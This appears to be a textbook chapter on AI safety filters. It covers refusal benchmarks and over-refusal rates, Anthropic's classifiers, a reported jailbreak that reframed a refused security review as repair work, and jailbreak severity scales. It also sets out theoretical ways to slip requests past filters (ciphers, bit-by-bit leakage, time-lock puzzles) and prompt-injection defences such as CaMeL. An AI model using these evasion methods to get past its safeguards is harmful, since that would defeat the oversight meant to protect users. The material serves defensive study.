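A test of refusals needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. For *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), experienced testers at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence, and criminal and financial activity. They also wrote a harmless prompt on a similar subject for each one. One pair concerns a 1950 robbery in Boston. The harmful version asks for a modernised account that explains how the robbers disable today's security systems, and the harmless version asks only what happened. A filter that blocks the whole subject would wrongly refuse the harmless version.

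For each harmful prompt, the testers wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous response would contain. Three language models answered these questions for every response, and the majority vote decided each question. The risk score is the average percentage of questions answered "yes", so a response that reveals only some of the dangerous details receives a partial score. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

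The table shows results for five of the 26 models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 21.7 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.7 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6% |

(The paper's abstract gives DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate as 0.06%, but that would be less than one prompt in 500.)

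Models that refused more harmless prompts usually gave fewer dangerous answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a somewhat lower risk score than o1 but refused four times as many harmless prompts. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored relatively badly on both measures, so its extra refusals had not made it safe, while Claude 4 Opus had fairly low scores on both. Each model is one point on its own trade-off curve, and these two appear to have very different curves.

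Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard ranks models by risk score alone and shows the refusal score in brackets, so a model that refused every request would come first.

The refusal score measures mistakes on sensitive subjects, where a historian or a safety officer would notice them. It can't be used as f in the bank's calculation, because most customers never ask about robberies or explosives. It may also understate mistakes close to the line, since a plain question about a 1950 robbery is very different from a request for help with a new one. Knight and colleagues used only single messages and left out cyberattacks because they found it hard to separate harmful from legitimate uses there.

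### Claude Fable 5's four kinds of cyber request

Much cybersecurity work is dual use, meaning it can serve both defenders and criminals. The two groups can make identical requests, so no threshold separates them cleanly.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
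| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing existing malware | Allow |

The prohibited category also includes work that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether stolen data could leave a network. Anthropic blocks help with this work because it benefits attackers much more than defenders.

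A search for a software flaw is low-risk if other widely available models could find the flaw, and high-risk if only Fable 5 or a top expert could. The line therefore depends on other companies' models as well as on the request, and a classifier would have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

Anthropic deals with part of this uncertainty through a "safety margin". It chooses a low threshold on the trade-off curve, so the classifiers let through only requests that look very clearly safe and block many that are probably harmless. The margin for Fable 5 was larger than for any earlier Claude model.

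The margin also limits some jailbreaks. An attacker who disguises a request just well enough to cross the boundary may reach only the low-risk work on the other side. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The margin offers less protection against a disguise that makes a very dangerous request look ordinary.

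### The biology classifier and the weaker model behind it

Anthropic set an even lower threshold for biology at first, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many from people who wanted to understand a lab result. Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

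Much work in biology is dual-use. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on a toxic component of snake venom. A classifier that blocks requests for mentioning pathogens or toxins will also block much legitimate medical work.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier after rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulting internal and external experts, and retraining the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, blocks on biology questions fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, coursework and much clinical work should now get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so the model is still unsuitable for professional drug research.

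Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't report a catch rate, so the 85% fall in blocks shows only one side of the trade-off. The fall could reflect a better classifier, a higher threshold or both. The retraining suggests that at least some of it came from a better classifier.

When Fable 5 blocks a request, the application usually passes it to a less capable model, which was Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity in July and Opus 5 for biology in August. A student with a harmless question still gets a reasonable answer, so the fallback reduces r, the harm from a needless refusal, and justifies a lower threshold.

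Falling back to a weaker model works when the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. An attacker who triggers the biology classifier gets only the help that Opus 5 will give. Fallback would do little to stop the fraudster in the bank example, because a weaker model can also write a convincing phishing message. The bank would need to refuse him outright or direct him to a member of staff.

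### Fuller access for vetted users

If the same request can come from a defender or a criminal, the operator can decide based on who is asking. Claude Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

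Vetting changes the base rate of attacks. If it cut the rate from one in a thousand requests to one in a million, the classifier with a 1% false positive rate would refuse more than 10,000 harmless requests for each attack it stopped. A much higher threshold makes sense for the vetted group, even with the same classifier and the same requests.

The operator then depends on the identity check. A criminal who steals a vetted researcher's login gets the researcher's access, and a vetted employee who turns dishonest keeps theirs. Vetting also favours people with a recognised employer over students, volunteers and independent researchers, some of whom find important flaws. An identity check also establishes only what it was designed to verify. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to treat its users differently by nationality, and the company had no reliable way to determine nationality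 while people were using the service.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. The order took effect at once, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The government let a set of US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day.

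The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers describing a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers asked several models for a security review of open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. According to an account quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers then presented the job as routine repair work and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

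According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. A second researcher had also claimed a jailbreak. This argument doesn't depend on the Amazon output being dangerous. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a more serious bypass could expose those abilities.

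Anthropic replied that the bypass had made Fable 5 identify several flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin and exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

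Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a strong commercial reason to want that result. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, offered some outside support. Kahn (2026) writes that she considered the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She was apparently the only outside expert to have seen the report, which Anthropic had given her, though Willison quotes her as saying that the company wasn't paying her.

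Moussouris argued that the requests had worked because they were defensive. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and a model that can't help with this is worse at securing code. She and others signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts were calling for the reversal, and that Moussouris believed no jailbreak had taken place. However, Fable 5 had refused the plain request, so the researchers did get past a safeguard, even if they gained nothing that weaker models couldn't provide.

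The two sides disagreed mainly about what an easy bypass implies. The government treated it as a sign that the other safeguards would fail too, while Anthropic argued that a safety margin exists to absorb this kind of failure. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the reported output was not very dangerous, but it can't tell us how much harder the next step would have been. Fable 5 later withstood the attacks in the July tests described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but Anthropic had changed its safeguards by then, and the tests used fixed attacks.

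Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic itself lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as a benign use. The company therefore made the model less useful for work it wanted to allow in order to stop a bypass whose output it considered unremarkable.

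### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

During the dispute, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious the bypass was. Security teams have long scored software flaws such as EchoLeak from 0 to 10 on a common scale, CVSS, but jailbreaks had no equivalent.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on scores on four axes:

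- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Output that an expert has to sort through, because much of it is wrong, scores lower.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that exposes a single flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
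- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero.

The scores are added together unless the capability gain is zero, in which case scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. Reviewers can't lower the resulting level, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer can't fix it quickly.

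If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that bypass would presumably be rated CJS-0. That rating depends almost entirely on the first axis, and therefore on which other tools the assessor tests and how well the assessor uses them. A company that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an incentive to find a cheap alternative that does the same job.

Techzine agreed that the June bypass was minor but objected to Anthropic's role in writing rules for the whole industry. It warned that such rules could entrench the companies that drafted them, and noted that OpenAI was not a listed partner.

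The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since published its own framework for grading jailbreaks. The framework scores four factors from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, and ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood. Version 1.0 came out in November 2026 and is open for comment until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on it before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

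| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Close to the same model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs experts to steer it | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

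The factors combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how much the other scores can change it. Tom's Hardware calls the design strikingly similar to Anthropic's but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. OpenAI belongs to the Forum, which weakens the objection that the leading companies have no shared body for these rules, though companies still dominate the drafting. Kumari reports that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks, which should show whether separate assessors reach similar scores.

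### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw that became public in December 2021, to illustrate why capability gain matters. The flaw affected Log4j, a logging component that much business software uses. If a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into systems around the world, and the jailbreak would have received a serious rating.

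If somebody uses a jailbreak to make a model find Log4Shell today, the model produces the same output, but the attacker gains nothing because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The rating is therefore CJS-0, even though only the available alternatives have changed.

A jailbreak's severity rating therefore needs a date, because it can later become too high or too low. A serious jailbreak becomes less serious once free tools can do the same work. A minor one may become more serious if the developer upgrades the model but keeps the same safeguards.

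The baseline also depends on the least protected model that can do the task. In FORTRESS, an attacker who could pick the most vulnerable model for each prompt reached a risk score of 89, compared with 78.1 for the worst single model. Techzine doubts that any framework written by US companies will bind Chinese developers whose models anyone can download and run without safeguards. If such a model matches Fable 5 at some task, a jailbreak that unlocks that task in Fable 5 scores zero on both scales.

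This is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, since blocking one source of freely available help achieves little. It would be a much weaker rule for deciding whether to have safeguards at all, because each developer could dismiss its own jailbreaks by pointing to another's model, and attackers would then have many sources to choose from.

A jailbreak with a low rating can still hurt people. The fraudster's jailbreak would probably provide no capability gain, because plenty of weaker models can write a phishing message, but a customer who believes the message could lose her savings. The Forum says developers should deal with jailbreaks that score zero through their ordinary policies and security practices.

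## Whether any filter can catch everything

Four papers use mathematics to argue that a bank can never improve its filter enough to block everything harmful. Their arguments apply only to filters that also let useful requests through, because a filter that refuses every request stops every attack.

### Programs, ciphers and the meaning of an answer

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules from semantic ones. A syntactic rule, such as a ban on a certain word, concerns the characters in a text. A semantic rule, such as a ban on malware, concerns what the text means or does.

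The argument about semantic rules starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. According to the theorem, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, such as deleting the user's files, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behaviour. For example, a program might run a calculation and delete the files only if the calculation ends. To judge this program, a filter would have to know whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always work that out. Models read and write programs, so a filter that must judge every program by its behaviour can't always be right. A more capable filter has the same limit because it is also an algorithm.

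Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and handle messages of limited length. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that a checker can, in principle, test one fixed, finite system by trying every case, but argues that no single procedure can certify all finite systems. Trying every case is infeasible in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 tokens.

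The theorem also allows a filter to block every program it can't prove safe. This would hardly affect the bank, because its customers don't ask for code, but it would ruin a coding assistant.

Glukhov and colleagues give another argument that does hold for answers of limited length. Suppose the model can apply any reversible transformation, such as a cipher, to its answer, and the user can reverse it. An enciphered phishing message is as useful to the fraudster as a plain one, so a consistent filter should block both. But any harmless-looking text could be a forbidden one in disguise, and a filter that receives only the answer can't determine which transformations the user knows. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that such a filter must forbid everything or permit everything. A filter as capable as the model would have the same limit, because it would still lack that information about the user.

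The conclusion holds only if the filter has to be certain. A weather forecast could in theory be a phishing message in disguise, but a real filter can let it through because this is unlikely, at the risk of an occasional mistake. A filter that may block some harmless text can also reject anything that looks like random characters, which would catch most ordinary ciphers. The strict result also does not cover filters that read the user's request as well as the output, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. The request will often describe the transformation, though working out what a complicated description does runs into the same difficulty as judging programs.

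A search for known passwords does not have to interpret the answer's meaning because, as Deep and colleagues explain, it compares the answer with a fixed set of values.

### Combining permitted answers

A filter could judge every answer correctly and still fail if the user splits a task across several conversations. Glukhov and colleagues express this as:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Here w is the forbidden text, e₁ to eₙ are permitted pieces, and S is the method for combining them. The filter receives only the pieces. Suitable pieces always exist, because any text can be split into letters and an assistant has to be able to output letters.

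The pieces aren't always useful to an attacker, however. A fraudster who requests a phishing message one letter at a time must already know the message. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the attack works only if the attacker knows how to combine the pieces and learns something from them, and that the risk must be assessed case by case.

They also describe an extreme version in which the user doesn't need to know the forbidden answer. Suppose the filter permits only two replies, "yes" and "no". A computer stores text as bits, so a model that follows instructions perfectly could reveal one bit of the forbidden answer with each reply. If the filter permits N different replies, each reply can carry up to log₂ N bits, and an answer of B bits takes at least:

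B ÷ log₂ N replies

A message of 1,000 characters, stored at 8 bits each, has 8,000 bits. Leaking the whole message would take 8,000 replies if the filter permits two possible replies, since each reveals one bit, and 800 if it permits 1,024, since each reveals 10 bits. A filter prevents any leak through its replies only if it always gives the same one.

This argument applies to short texts as well as long ones. A more capable output filter would not help, since every reply is harmless by itself. But for the attack to work, the model would have to use the same hidden answer each time and make no mistakes. The input filter would also have to let through a long series of very odd requests, which the bank could notice.

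Glukhov and colleagues describe a much stricter filter that would prevent this. It permits only requests and replies that fit templates the developer has checked in advance, such as a request to schedule a meeting with a named person on a given date. If the replies are also fixed for each template, the developer can replace the model with a lookup table. A bank could use templates for balance enquiries, but an assistant limited to them could no longer discuss the contractor's letter.

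### Filters weaker than the model

Operators like small filters because they need little computing power to run on every message. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker can exploit the difference in computing power between such a filter and the model it protects.

Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle lets someone lock a message quickly, while opening it takes a chosen number of steps, t, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have good candidates for such puzzles but no proof that they are secure. The one that Ball and colleagues use asks for:

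r^(2^t) mod n

To solve it, start with the number r, square it t times, and keep only the remainder after division by n. The number n is the product of two primes, p and q. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent to:

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

For example, let n = 35, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 35 gives 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 35 is 5 × 7, so they can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ with 16, its remainder after division by 24. They then calculate 2¹⁶ mod 35, which takes only four squarings and also gives 16. With large primes and a very large t, this shortcut is still fast, but squaring t times is extremely slow.

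In the theorem, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution, producing a random-looking string. A text generator normally uses random numbers to choose each next token. The attacker uses the string in place of those numbers, so the resulting prompt reads like a harmless one from the same generator. The target model recovers the string from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that can run for far fewer than t steps cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

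The argument holds even when prompt length is limited, as long as a prompt can hold the locked request. Letting the filter block some harmless prompts doesn't help, because it can't distinguish them from the hidden attacks and so must block nearly the same share of each. To stop 99% of the attacks, it would have to refuse about 99% of the harmless prompts.

The main theorem does not cover a filter with as much computing time as the model, because such a filter could solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues reply that an operator with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. For the bank, cost is the main consideration in running a second large model as a filter.

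Ball and colleagues also prove that more powerful filters can fail under different conditions. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a public key that the attacker can use, even a filter with much more computing time than the model can fail. This requires a model that cooperates with attackers, perhaps because someone has tampered with it. An output filter more powerful than the model can also fail if the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, as in the paper's example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They agree that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

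The theorem's main weakness is that it concerns a model designed to find and solve hidden puzzles. It proves that such a model could exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but answer that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed only theoretical. These precedents are a reason to take the result seriously, but they aren't evidence that any commercial model behaves this way. A simpler form of the problem does occur in practice when a large model decodes a message that a small classifier can't.

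Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make a model safe with external filters alone and must build judgement into the model. Their theorem about prompts covers filters that can query the model but lack full access to its architecture and weights, so it doesn't rule out a probe that reads the model's activations.

### Vassilev's argument from Gödel's theorem

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes the broadest claim, which is that some prompt will defeat any finite set of guardrails. Apostol Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. He assumes only that AI systems operate by computation. The proof has four steps:

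1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many shorter programs, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs and output the first prompt with a valid proof. Storing n takes only about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for a large n the whole program is shorter than n bits.
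4. This short program would then output a prompt that no short program can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

Vassilev concludes from this that any policy will miss some adversarial prompts, but the proof as written doesn't establish that. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a request for a phishing message without knowing the shortest program that would output the request. The proof even takes the prompt x from the set that the policy already blocks.

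A rule that refuses everything is also a finite guardrail, and no prompt defeats it. The theorem doesn't require a guardrail to be useful, and without that requirement the broad claim is false.

Vassilev offers a version of the theorem for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement about program length is false. This case doesn't support the theorem, because a checker that fails to verify a false statement hasn't missed a truth. Vassilev is right, though, that nobody has the resources to test every prompt that fits into a modern context window. His argument applies equally to weak and capable filters, since both perform computation.

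### Adding usefulness to the theorem

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, make usefulness an explicit condition. They consider a defence D that rewrites each prompt x before the model receives it. A function f scores how harmful the result of a prompt would be, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. They prove that D can't have all three of these properties:

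- Similar prompts receive similar rewrites.
- Safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- Every rewritten prompt is safe.

Suppose we gradually change a safe prompt into an unsafe one. D leaves the prompt unchanged while its score is below τ. Because D's output can't jump suddenly, D must also leave the prompt unchanged when its score reaches exactly τ, where it is unsafe by definition. If D didn't have to leave safe prompts unchanged, it could block everything harmful by replacing every message with the same harmless sentence, but then every customer would get the same answer.

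The theorem has little bearing on the bank's filter. It guarantees only that a prompt exactly at the threshold gets through, and Bhatt and colleagues need a further assumption about how steeply harm rises to show that clearly unsafe prompts do too. They also exclude output filters, safety training and classifiers that reject prompts. A classifier that accepts one message and rejects a very similar one makes a sudden jump, which the theorem's assumptions don't allow.

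### What a bypass costs

An attacker may be unable to find a bypass even when one has been proven to exist. If one message in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ defeated a filter, nobody would find it without something to guide the search. Ball and colleagues describe an efficient attack, but it works on a model built for their proof.

Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker then needs 1/p attempts on average. If each use of the bypass is worth v, and the attacker can use it N times before the operator closes it, the search does not pay when:

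c ÷ p > v × N

If each attempt costs $0.10 and one in 10,000 succeeds, finding a bypass costs $1,000 on average. A fraudster who earns $50 per use and gets 100 uses takes in $5,000, so the search is worthwhile. If the bank closes the bypass after ten uses, he takes in only $500 and loses money.

NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* sets out Vassilev's recommendation that organisations constantly test their systems for new attacks, update their guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Testing and updating make the next bypass harder to find, which lowers p, and fast repairs lower N. Limiting the damage often lowers v. The aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. Vassilev calls this partial security. The repeated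 failure of published defences against adaptive attackers also supports his advice, so that advice doesn't depend on his theorem.

It is uncertain whether defenders can make attacks expensive enough to deter attackers. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of one kind of search for a working attack ranged from $58 to more than $14,000, depending on the model. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan AI, says in The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* that determined people can get past guardrails, sometimes without much effort. Attackers can also share what they find, so many people can use the result of a search that one person paid for. Vassilev warns that when a weakness is found in one company's system, attacks on others with the same weakness usually follow soon afterwards.

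An attacker who wants help with a biological weapon, rather than money, may be willing to spend everything they have, so a bypass must cost more than their whole budget to stop them. Vassilev compares this goal to the market for previously unknown flaws in conventional software, which often took a state's resources to find and exploit. A price that high would stop most criminals, but some governments could still pay it.

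## Limiting what a deceived model can do

If determined attackers can get past any useful filter, the bank should plan for the model to follow the hidden instruction in the contractor's letter. The bank's software sends the assistant's e-mails, so it can block an e-mail that would give the customer's balance to a stranger, even if the letter has deceived the model.

Detecting hostile text requires interpreting what it means, whereas ordinary code can check permissions, such as whether a session may e-mail a given address, and return the same result every time. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompt injection in agents as a problem of authorisation rather than content. The paper notes that parameterised queries, not better detection, ended SQL injection.

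Security engineers have called such a check a reference monitor since the 1970s. It must cover every action, be impossible for the programs it controls to alter, and be small enough for people to verify.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Before writing any rules, a developer can check which abilities an agent combines. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) names three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The bank's assistant has all three, since it can read the customer's account, process the contractor's letter and send e-mail. Removing any one prevents the theft. The third is easy to overlook because a link or an image in the answer can also carry data out, as EchoLeak demonstrated.

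The trifecta covers only data theft. An injection that makes an agent delete files or move money needs no channel to the attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the private data condition to include sensitive systems, and the external communication condition to include changing anything. Meta advises that an agent should meet at most two of the three conditions in one session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

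The bank has three ways to comply:

| Property the bank gives up | What the assistant may still do | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Read her account and send e-mail | She can't upload the letter |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Read the letter and send e-mail | It can't check what her loan covers |
| Changing things or communicating externally | Read the letter and her account, and e-mail only the address on file | It can't write to the contractor for her |

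The last option suits this customer best, since she only wants a summary for herself. The first is harder than it looks because her account history contains payment references written by everyone who has sent her money, and the bank would have to withhold those as well as the letter.

In *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025), Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without the second property should be able to change only systems that don't matter, such as a test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

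Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but it leaves developers to decide which systems are sensitive. A bank might not treat its appointment calendar as sensitive, and a planted instruction could then cancel a customer's mortgage meeting. The remaining pair, untrusted text and private data, is also risky, because an assistant that can't send anything can still give the customer a false account number, and she may then make the payment herself. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers.

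### Willison's two models

Many useful tasks need all three properties, so researchers have looked for ways to separate them inside one application. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

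Suppose the customer asks for a summary of the letter. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the letter and store it as $VAR1, then to have the quarantined model summarise $VAR1 and store the result as $VAR2, and finally to display $VAR2 to the customer. The privileged model handles only the variable names, so an instruction in the letter can't reach the model that has the tools.

Free text from the quarantined model could carry the injection to the privileged one, so the controller may pass an answer between them only if ordinary code can check it, for example by confirming that it is one of five fixed categories.

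Willison called his solution "pretty bad", because it complicates the software and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also has a flaw that he learned of only two years later. Suppose the customer wants her loan approval sent to the contractor at the address in his letter, but a thief has added hidden text to the letter. The privileged model's plan is correct and is never altered, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and the hidden text can make it return the thief's address instead. The controller then sends the approval to the thief.

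### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described that flaw in 2025 and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. For the customer's request, the program might look like this:

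```
letter   = read_upload("contractor letter")
address  = ask_isolated_model("Find the sender's e-mail address", letter)
approval = get_loan_approval()
send_email(to=address, attachment=approval)
```

CaMeL then handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the customer's request alone, before anything opens the letter. Text in the letter can't add a line to it.
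2. A purpose-built interpreter, the software that executes the program, runs the first line and labels the result as coming from the letter.
3. The isolated model reads the letter and has to return something in the form of an e-mail address. The address inherits the letter's label.
4. The interpreter fetches the loan approval and labels it as a bank record, along with who may read it.
5. Before it sends the e-mail, the interpreter checks the bank's policy, which might allow only recipients the customer already trusts. If the address is not among them, the interpreter asks her.

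The labels follow the data through every calculation. If the program computes z from x and y, then:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

The symbol ∪ means that z carries the sources of both. A value calculated from the letter and a bank record therefore still counts as coming partly from the contractor, however many steps later the program uses it.

The original attack fails at the first step because the program has no line that looks up the balance. The thief's altered address gets as far as the last step. If the customer's trusted list contains the contractor's real address, the altered one won't match it, and the e-mail stops there. If the contractor is new to the customer, his real address would trigger the same question as the altered one, so the outcome depends on whether she notices the difference.

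According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces used to test agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. No injection of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than spotlighting, sandwiching, or filtering out tools that a task doesn't need.

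CaMeL's developers also found side channels, which leak data through a program's behaviour in ways the labels don't track. For example, if a program sends one reminder for each overdue payment, anyone who can count the reminders can learn how many payments are overdue, even if the text is harmless. The developers demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind and concluded that CaMeL remains vulnerable to them.

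### Six design patterns

Most developers won't build an interpreter, and many applications don't need one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to restrict an agent. All six are based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
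|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it is in the data |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for instance, only yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
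| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads the data | Falsify the values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, but not the wording of the reply |

The last pattern is for applications whose users may be hostile. Suppose a customer slips an instruction to waive a fee into a question about charges. The model first turns the question into a database search. The application then deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its answer from the search results alone.

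The patterns differ mainly in how much flexibility they give up. An action selector would suit customers who want their balance or a replacement card, but it couldn't discuss the letter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an e-mail assistant with a fixed plan to lose little flexibility in most cases, because the sequence of actions should rarely depend on what an e-mail contains. They don't expect any of the patterns to protect a general-purpose agent, which has to be able to do almost anything.

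### Progent's rules for each tool

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a checkpoint between an existing agent and its tools. A policy lists the permitted calls and sets conditions on their arguments, such as allowing e-mail only to the address on file. Ordinary code checks every call against the policy and blocks any that match no rule.

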